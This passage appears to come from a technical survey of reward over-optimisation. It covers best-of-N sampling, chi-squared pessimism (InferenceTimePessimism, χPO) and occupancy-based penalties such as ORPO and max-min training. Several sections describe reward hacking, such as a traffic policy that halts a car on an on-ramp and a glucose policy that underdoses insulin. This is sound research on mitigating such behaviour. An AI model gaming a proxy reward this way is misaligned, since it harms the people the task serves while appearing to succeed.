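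Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot achieve a better rate than this $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, because every choice of N does badly in one of two situations. In the first, a single response is worth 1 and all others 0, and the reference policy produces the good one with probability $1/(4N^2)$. A comparison policy that produces it with probability $1/(2N)$ has a coverage coefficient of only about 2. The N draws include the good response with probability at most $1/(4N)$, so any rule that returns one of them has a regret of at least $1/(4N)$, even with a perfect reward model. A larger N reduces this loss, but in the second situation, the construction described earlier, rare over-rated responses can cause a regret of about $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. The larger of $1/N$ and $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ is smallest at $N=\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, where both equal $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

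Best-of-N does better when the comparison policy's largest density ratio, $C_\infty$, is small. The imaginary sampler can then set its threshold to $M=C_\infty$, which no density ratio exceeds, so the first term of the bound becomes $e^{-N/C_\infty}$. With N of about $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)}\,\varepsilon$, which is again proportional to $\varepsilon$ apart from the logarithm.

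How much this helps depends on the task. In the example with one good response, $C$ is about 2 but $C_\infty$ is $2N$. If answers are either right or wrong, $\pi^*$ can be the reference policy restricted to right answers. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, the density ratio is then 5 for every right answer, so $C$ and $C_\infty$ are both 5 and a well-chosen $N$ is nearly optimal.

The table applies the simplified bound $C/N+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ to the rare-error example, in which one reference response in a thousand is bad but gets the top score. The comparison policy always gives the ordinary response.

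| N | Chance of a bad response | Actual regret | Simplified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.048 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.316 | 1.00 |

The bound is smallest near N = 16, but the actual regret is smallest at N = 1, because a single draw is almost always the ordinary response and further draws only add risk. The bound must also hold when good responses are rare. It is forty times too high at N = 10, but only about three times too high at N = 1,000, where best-of-N returns the bad response more than half the time.

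### InferenceTimePessimism

The number of draws, N, has two jobs in best-of-N. It determines how thoroughly the method searches and also how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses a second parameter, $\beta$, to set the degree of caution. It aims to sample from the policy that maximises

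$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\frac\beta2\,\big(C(\pi)-1\big).$$

The penalty is half the chi-squared divergence times $\beta$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best density ratio rises in a straight line with the learned reward, except that it cannot be negative:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below $\lambda$ get zero probability. Under a KL penalty, the density ratio grows exponentially with the learned reward instead.

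The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from N draws. Suppose five draws have learned rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If all five had positive weights, $\lambda$ would be the mean reward minus $\beta$, or 0.36. The lowest reward is below this, so the algorithm drops that response and solves for $\lambda$ again with the other four. It repeats this until every remaining reward is above $\lambda$. In this example, the top two responses remain and $\lambda=0.55$. Their weights are $(0.7-0.55)/0.1=1.5$ and $(0.9-0.55)/0.1=3.5$. The other three weights are zero, so the five average 1, as required.

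It then goes through another N draws and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, $(1-\lambda)/\beta=4.5$. A response with a learned reward of 0.9 has a 78% chance of being accepted, and one with 0.7 has a 33% chance. The algorithm returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

The guarantee follows from the three-part split of the regret. Since $\pi_\beta$ maximises the penalised objective, the learned advantage of $\pi^*$ is at most $\frac\beta2\big(C(\pi^*)-C(\pi_\beta)\big)$. The under-rating and over-rating are at most $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt{C(\pi_\beta)}\,\varepsilon$. Adding the three gives

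$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\le\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon+\frac\beta2C(\pi^*)+\Big[\sqrt{C(\pi_\beta)}\,\varepsilon-\frac\beta2C(\pi_\beta)\Big].$$

The bracket contains everything that depends on the optimised policy's coverage. It cannot exceed $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, because beyond a certain point the penalty grows faster than the possible over-rating. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, the whole bound is $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\varepsilon$, which is eight times the loss that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that the sampling steps add only another constant factor if $N$ is large enough.

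In the rare-error example, this choice of $\beta$ is about 0.032. The policy then gives the bad response 1.7% of the time and has a regret of 0.008, within the guarantee of 0.063. A KL penalty with the same $\beta$ would make 99.99% of responses bad. It would need a $\beta$ of about 0.18 to keep bad responses to 1.7%.

Drawing more responses does not weaken the guarantee. A larger N only brings the output closer to $\pi_\beta$, under which no response is more than $1+1/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy. For $\beta=0.032$ that limit is about 33, whereas the limit for best-of-N rises with every draw. If true reward starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall somewhat as N grows, but not below that level.

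The method needs somewhat more computation than best-of-N at its best setting, because the number of draws grows roughly as $\sqrt C/\varepsilon$, compared with $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues show that the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ is unavoidable for any algorithm that reaches the optimal regret. Rejection sampling for a KL-penalised policy can require far more draws, since the number may grow as $e^{1/\beta}$.

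A developer usually knows neither $C$ nor $\varepsilon$, so cannot calculate the best $\beta$. A moderate mistake is tolerable. If $\beta$ is four times too large or too small, the guarantee loosens from $2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ to about $3.1\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. For best-of-N, knowing both quantities would not be enough, because no N achieves the optimal rate in every case.

### Tests on maths and science questions

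Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (harder maths) and college-level maths and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each question, they sampled about 20,000 responses from a language model and repeatedly drew random subsets to simulate each method. True reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Mistral-7B, for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a larger one, ArmoRM.

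| Task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OpenAssistant | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| MATH | OpenAssistant | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| MMLU | OpenAssistant | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +102.1 | +91.4 |
| MMLU | ArmoRM | +22.2 | +24.6 |

Standard errors are about 2 points on GSM8K and 7 to 10 points on the other two tasks. Caution clearly helped with the weaker reward model on GSM8K and MATH. With the stronger one, it lowered performance on GSM8K by about 10 points, and the other differences are too small to distinguish from noise. Huang and colleagues plotted the reward scores for one GSM8K question and found that ArmoRM scored the best correct response above every incorrect one. In such a case, best-of-N becomes more reliable as N grows, so caution can only make the results worse.

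The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the results use the best $\beta$ for each case but a fixed N of 8,192. When Huang and colleagues tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, in which answers are either right or wrong, so $C$ equals $C_\infty$. They expect a larger difference when the true reward has many levels, such as when it also measures whether each step of a proof is correct. A small trial on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was too noisy to show which method was better.

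Finding the best $\beta$ required an answer key, which a developer would not have for most tasks. Hsu and colleagues treat best-of-N as the optimistic extreme and InferenceTimePessimism as the pessimistic extreme, and propose a rule between the two.

### χPO: building the penalty into training

InferenceTimePessimism has to draw many responses every time someone uses the model. A developer can instead use χPO to train the language model under a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues introduced χPO in 2024 as a small change to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

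DPO uses the exact solution under a KL penalty, in which the density ratio $w$ of a response is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Read backwards, this says that the response's reward is $\beta\ln w$ plus a constant for the prompt. Any language model therefore implies a reward function, and DPO adjusts the model until that reward function fits the raters' choices. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(w_c)-\beta\,\phi(w_r)\big),$$

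where $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\phi(w)=\ln w$. χPO replaces this with $\phi(w)=w+\ln w$ and clips the difference between the two implied rewards.

The extra $w$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model must assign one response a reward 1 higher than another whose density ratio is 1. DPO must make the better response 22,026 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while χPO must make it only 8.8 times as likely. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the method could then no longer recover the reward from the policy. Any smaller positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

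With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the regret of χPO against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training could choose from and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. A further factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because large reward gaps are hard to learn from choices. The important feature is that only the comparison policy's coverage appears. A developer who does not know $C$ can set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and then has $C$ in the bound in place of $\sqrt C$.

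The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the set of available policies includes the best one under the penalty. If preferences can be circular, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out, no algorithm has a guarantee of this kind. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the reference policy covers a best policy well. Every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

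### Why a KL penalty can miss the guarantee

The same KL penalty can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Huang and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts. For each prompt, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$, and a filler answer otherwise.

| | Safe | Filler | Rare answer A | Rare answer B |
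|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, prompt 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward, prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.1 is illustrative; the proof uses whichever value is hardest for the KL penalty. The learner knows that one of the rare answers to prompt 2 is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. With $n$ comparisons, the chance that neither appears in the data for that prompt is more than one in three, and the learner may then give the high reward to B. It cannot tell A from B in that case, but it should at least match a policy that always gives the safe answer, whose coverage coefficient is 2.

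A strong KL penalty leaves the filler answer too common on prompt 1, where the safe answer is only slightly better, while a weak one gives B most of the probability on prompt 2. For $n=1{,}000$, the average regret is 0.031 under a KL penalty with the best possible $\beta$, and 0.009 under χPO's penalty with $\beta=1/\sqrt n$. For $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the average regrets are 0.009 and 0.00006. With the hardest value for the safe answer, regret under a KL penalty shrinks no faster than $1/\ln n$, so halving it requires squaring the amount of data.

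The same example may explain why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data less likely. B never appeared in the data, and if $\beta$ is small, DPO moves so much probability to B that every response that did appear becomes less likely.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia-1B, a small open language model. They used GPT-4o to measure how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline.

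| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO, a $\beta$ of 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO tolerates bad settings much better, although its win rate also fell below 50% after four passes at the larger $\beta$. Part of the gap at equal $\beta$ arises because χPO's penalty is stronger, and its policies stayed closer to the reference policy. The experiment used one small model and one task, so it is weak evidence about larger systems.

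### If the goal is to win comparisons

The case against best-of-N depends on measuring success by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this average may mean little when raters only choose between two responses. They measure success by win rate, the probability that a policy's response is truly better than one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They also replace the reward error $\varepsilon$ with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is how often the learned and true rewards rank two reference responses differently. Multiplying every learned reward by 10 leaves best-of-N's choices and the pairwise error unchanged, but can greatly increase $\varepsilon$.

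By this standard, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its loss in win rate against $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})},$$

where $\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ loses if one caps all its density ratios at $M$. Sriraman and Block prove that every algorithm faces nearly the same trade-off. They also show that the chi-squared rule can do worse by any factor one cares to name than a simpler rule of their own, even when both use their best settings. In addition, they point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better than the chi-squared rule or needed fewer draws.

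Making N too large is still harmful. In the rare-error example, the pairwise error is only 0.002, yet best-of-1,000 has a win rate of about 18%. Sriraman and Block's rule avoids this by drawing N responses and returning one at random from the $N/M$ with the highest scores. With $M=10$, it picks from the top tenth, and about 1% of its responses are bad however large N becomes, so its win rate stays near 50%. The rule is easier to run than InferenceTimePessimism because it needs no normalising constant or rejection step, but the developer still has to choose $M$.

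Which rule is better therefore depends on whether the size of a loss matters. Win rate counts a disastrous response as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly worse one. The policy described earlier, which chooses a behaviour worth −999 once in a hundred times, loses about 10 in average true reward but at most one percentage point in win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average true reward.

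## What changes when the policy acts over many steps?

So far, each prompt received one response, and the response had no effect on later prompts. But an agent that drives a car or doses insulin affects the states it visits next. A small change in how it acts can therefore cause a large change in how often it visits each state.

### Return as an average over states and actions

The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

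$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. If we also multiply the return by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the scale of a single reward, then

$$J(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r^*(s,a).$$

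The second step only regroups the sum by state and action instead of by time. It multiplies the reward of each state and action by the share of time spent there.

The earlier bounds therefore still hold if we replace the response with a state and action and use $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ as the density ratio. The over-rating is still at most $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. But $C$ can now be large even when the two policies almost always act alike.

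Suppose a robot works in a hall with a door that locks behind it. At each step in the hall, the robot goes through the door with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and 1% under a new policy. The policies are otherwise identical. With $\gamma=0.99$, the robot spends 0.01% of its discounted time beyond the door under the reference policy and 50% under the new one. The KL divergence between the policies' actions in the hall is only 0.08 nats per step, but the coverage coefficient of their occupancy measures is about 2,500. If the learned reward is correct in the hall and 1 too high beyond the door, the reward error is 0.01, but the learned reward overrates the new policy by 0.5. If the door didn't lock and the robot came straight back, it would spend only about 1% of its time beyond the door under the new policy.

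### Trajectory ratios and occupancy ratios

Another way to compare two policies is to multiply the ratios of their action probabilities along a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Small differences compound, as they do over the tokens of a long response, so a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives about 13,800 over 100 steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this growth the "curse of horizon". It adds that trajectory ratios are unnecessary when the next state depends only on the current state and action, because the ratio of the time the two policies spend in each state is then enough.

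*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) illustrates the difference with two policies that mirror each other. In a numerical version, the states form a ring and the agent starts at a random point. The reference policy steps clockwise 60% of the time, and the new policy steps anticlockwise 60% of the time. Each policy spends equal time in every state, so the occupancy ratio is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for one action, 0.67 or 1.5, and $C$ is 1.17 however long the episode lasts. The coverage coefficient for whole trajectories of 100 steps is about 5 million.

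The occupancy ratio averages the trajectory ratios of all the histories that lead to the same state and action, so its coverage coefficient is never larger. (When the aim is to estimate a return from old data, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) finds that even exact occupancy ratios do not guarantee a less noisy estimate in general.)

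This advantage disappears if a rater scores the whole episode instead of each step, because the trajectory ratio is then the relevant one. It also disappears if every state has only one possible history, as in generated text when the state is all the tokens so far, or for an agent whose state is its full transcript. The occupancy ratio is then the product of all the action ratios up to that point. That ratio can be smaller only if the reward depends on something that many transcripts share, such as the current contents of a database.

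### A reward that correlates with the true one

Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures to define reward hacking. Let $\hat Z$ and $Z^*$ be the learned and true rewards after subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations, $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$. The learned reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat Z\,Z^*\big]=r>0.$$

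(Here plain $r$ is a correlation, not a reward.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that are not reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also excludes the rare-error example. All responses in that example have the same rewards except one, which has a higher learned reward and a lower true reward, so the correlation is −1 even though the reward error is only 0.032. A small error implies a high correlation only if it is small compared with the variation in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation $r$ is at least 0.9.

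To bound the true improvement, split the learned reward into a part that the true reward explains and a remainder $U$:

$$\hat Z=rZ^*+U.$$

Under the reference policy, $U$ averages zero and its variance is $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. Under the new policy, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[U]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)\,U]\le\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz step from the single-response bounds. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ enters because it is the mean square of $w-1$ under the reference policy. Averaging $\hat Z=rZ^*+U$ under the new policy and rearranging gives

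$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose $r$ is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 4 and training has raised the learned reward by 1.5 standard deviations. The deduction is $\sqrt{0.36\times4}=1.2$, so the true reward must have risen by at least $(1.5-1.2)/0.8$, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If $r$ were 0.6, the deduction would be 1.6 and the bound would be negative, so the true reward might have fallen.

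The bound is positive only if the policy moves efficiently towards high learned reward. The gain in learned reward equals $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the correlation between the density ratio and the learned reward, so that correlation must exceed $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This threshold is 0.44 for $r=0.9$ but 0.95 for $r=0.3$, and the environment may not allow a correlation that high. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$ between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In their examples, the learned reward varies partly with the starting state, which the policy cannot choose.

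### Why a penalty on actions can fail

The bound suggests maximising $\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Penalising the difference between the policies' actions is easier, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average divergence per step cannot guarantee an improvement. For any such penalty fixed in advance, they construct an environment where it fails.

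The environment has four states. An agent in the first two states never leaves them, and the learned and true rewards agree there. In the third, the true reward is 1 and the learned reward is −1, and in the fourth these values are reversed. An agent in the third state can move to the fourth but not back. In this example, $r=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The reference policy makes the move with 1% probability at each step, and a new policy raises this to 2%. The true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the learned reward rises by the same amount, while the KL divergence between actions averages only 0.0003 nats per step. If the horizon is longer and the move proportionally rarer, the loss stays about the same but the divergence approaches zero. The occupancy bound for this change is −0.12, which does not certify the new policy as an improvement.

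Summing the KL divergence over the steps instead of averaging it would close this loophole, because the discounted sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. But a small KL divergence gives no protection if the reward error is heavy-tailed.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A developer cannot usually calculate occupancy ratios directly, because they depend on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate them with a discriminator, a network $d(s,a)$ that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour by minimising

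$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d})\big].$$

For each state and action, this loss is smallest when $e^d=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The average of $e^d-1$ over the new policy's behaviour then estimates the chi-squared divergence. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and training the policy on the adjusted reward

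$$\hat r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\,e^{d(s,a)}.$$

The guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. To keep training stable, ORPO clips the penalty and drops the highest and lowest 1% of values when it averages $e^d$. Suppose a policy spends 0.5% of its time on a behaviour that the reference policy spends one billionth of its time on. The true chi-squared divergence is about 25,000, nearly all of it from that behaviour, but the trimmed average leaves the behaviour out. With $r=0.9$, the deduction in the bound should be 69 standard deviations, but the estimated deduction could be near zero.

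In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove that the discriminator's error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Their theorem assumes that the true ratio lies between fixed limits, and the error is the average absolute error under the reference policy. By that measure, ignoring the rare behaviour above produces an error of only 0.005. They also find that ORPO trained its discriminator too little. In a traffic simulator, its policy spent 0.038% of its time on behaviour that the reference policy never showed, and longer discriminator training reduced this to 0.018%.

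### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulators where unrestricted optimisation leads to reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, a policy that optimises average speed instead of commute time stops an automated car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows quickly while the cars behind the stopped car wait indefinitely. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost. In the glucose simulator, the policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin over health. In the RLHF test, they optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

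The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
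| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as for actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as for actions |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run |

The glucose result is the strongest evidence for occupancy penalties. Penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap to training on the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. In traffic, all four penalties worked about equally well.

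The pandemic result shows how much a penalty can limit improvement. Even the best variant, a KL penalty on states alone, reached only −10.24, about a fifth of the possible gain. Good lockdown policies may be too unlike the reference policy to be reached under any such penalty. Penalising states alone was not reliably better, either. In traffic, it reached only −2.18 with chi-squared divergence, barely above the reference policy.

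The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker, since most of the differences are small. Each episode in the RLHF test is a single response, so occupancy and action penalties coincide. The main advantage of chi-squared in that test was consistency. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all five chi-squared runs had win rates between 52% and 54% against the reference policy, while one of the five KL runs fell to 12%.

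Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a developer could not do. In traffic, a chi-squared occupancy penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54,000, almost as bad as no penalty. Training can also fail when the penalty is strong enough in theory. In the glucose simulator, training with $\lambda=\hat\sigma$, the largest value that the theory can require, gave −113,300, well below the reference policy's −72,600. A perfect optimiser could never do worse than the reference policy at that strength, because keeping that policy would score better. Errors in the discriminator or in policy training can therefore undo the guarantee.

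### Training against the worst consistent reward

Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the known correlation. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in learned reward, in standard deviations. Every true reward with correlation $r$ has the form

$$Z^*=r\hat Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,V,$$

where $V$ has variance 1, averages zero and is uncorrelated with $\hat Z$ under the reference policy. The new policy's average of $V$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)V]$. We can split $w-1$ into $g\hat Z$ and a remainder with variance $\chi^2-g^2$. Only the remainder matters, because $V$ is uncorrelated with $\hat Z$, and the worst $V$ is a negative multiple of it. The lowest possible improvement in true reward, again in standard deviations, is therefore

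$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The worst true reward is low wherever the policy spends extra time that the learned reward does not explain. For the earlier example with $r=0.8$, $g=1.5$ and $\chi^2=4$, the new bound is 0.41, slightly above the previous bound of 0.38. Both bounds are positive exactly when $g>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The new bound is the exact worst case, so maximising it can lead to a different policy than maximising the previous one.

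The next table compares this max-min method with ORPO. True rewards are on each simulator's own scale, with glucose in thousands. The worst case is in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. It excludes behaviour that the reference policy never shows, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

| Test | $r$ used | Reference: true reward | ORPO: true reward | Max-min: true reward | ORPO: worst case | Max-min: worst case |
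|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method greatly improves the worst case, but its true reward is about the same as ORPO's or lower in three of the four tests. Part of the improvement comes from training the discriminator for longer, which alone raised ORPO's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8 in the glucose test.

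All the worst cases in the table are negative, while the reference policy's worst case is exactly zero. By the standard the method optimises, keeping the reference policy would therefore have been better than using any of the trained policies. The very large losses also come from implausible rewards, because the worst reward falls without limit as the density ratio rises.

Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a narrower set of rewards, non-negative weighted sums of known features such as speed and acceleration. The worst case was then positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic test. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing in training, so the guarantee depends on listing every feature that matters.

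### Choosing the correlation

Both methods use $r$, which can't be calculated without the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of reference behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for $r$. If 100 measurements give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. This works only if someone can score individual states and actions accurately. A sample can also miss rare errors. For the earlier reward model with an error of 1,000 on one response in a billion, almost any sample would give a correlation of 1 and therefore a penalty of zero.

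In theory, assuming too low a value of $r$ is safe, because it only makes the worst case worse for any policy with a positive learned gain. In practice, the max-min method was very sensitive to the choice of $r$. Liu and colleagues trained it in the traffic test with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and seven of them gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, as did every value from 0.1 to 0.6 in the pandemic test. For their main results, they chose the $r$ with the best worst-case score. This does not require the true reward, but the worst case at each $r$ is taken over a different set of possible rewards. They also propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all values of $r$, but leave this for future work.

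*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither $r$ nor a reference policy. When an agent observes a new step, it forecasts the policies it would learn with and without that step. It scores both with its current estimate of return and discards the step if including it would lower the score. If the estimate is within some margin of the true return for both policies, accepting a step can lower the true return by at most twice that margin, compared with discarding it. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, it must start from data without reward hacking, and most of the experiments used the simulator's true dynamics to score the forecasts. The guarantee also requires accurate return estimates for policies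 the agent has not yet tried, so it depends on how well the learned reward generalises.

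## Can reweighting the old preference data correct for the shift?

The bounds so far take the reward model as given. A developer could instead refit it to be accurate on the new policy's responses, giving each old comparison more weight if the new policy would be likely to produce the responses in it. This method, called importance weighting, needs no new labels, but after a large change in policy the old labels contain very little information about the new behaviour.

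### The weighted loss

Importance weighting applies the density ratio $w$ of the new policy $\pi$ to the training loss. A comparison involves two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios. If $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on one comparison, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\pi}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\ell\big].$$

The raters' choice probabilities cancel, because raters judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. The developer can compute both ratios exactly from the two language models.

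In the mild shift, where answer B rises from 10% to 50% of responses, a pair of B answers gets a weight of 25, a mixed pair 2.78 and a pair of A answers 0.31. These pairs make up 1%, 18% and 81% of the old data. After weighting, they make up 25%, 50% and 25%, the same shares as in fresh data from the new policy.

### When weighting changes the fit

If the class of reward models contains the true reward and comparisons are unlimited, the unweighted fit recovers the true reward (up to a constant for each prompt) on every response the reference policy can produce, so weighting has nothing to correct.

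With limited data, weighting can do harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that the ordinary unweighted fit, which makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, has the lowest worst-case error of any method on the new distribution, up to a constant factor. The result requires that the model class contain the true model and that the sample be large enough, but it holds even if the density ratios are arbitrarily large.

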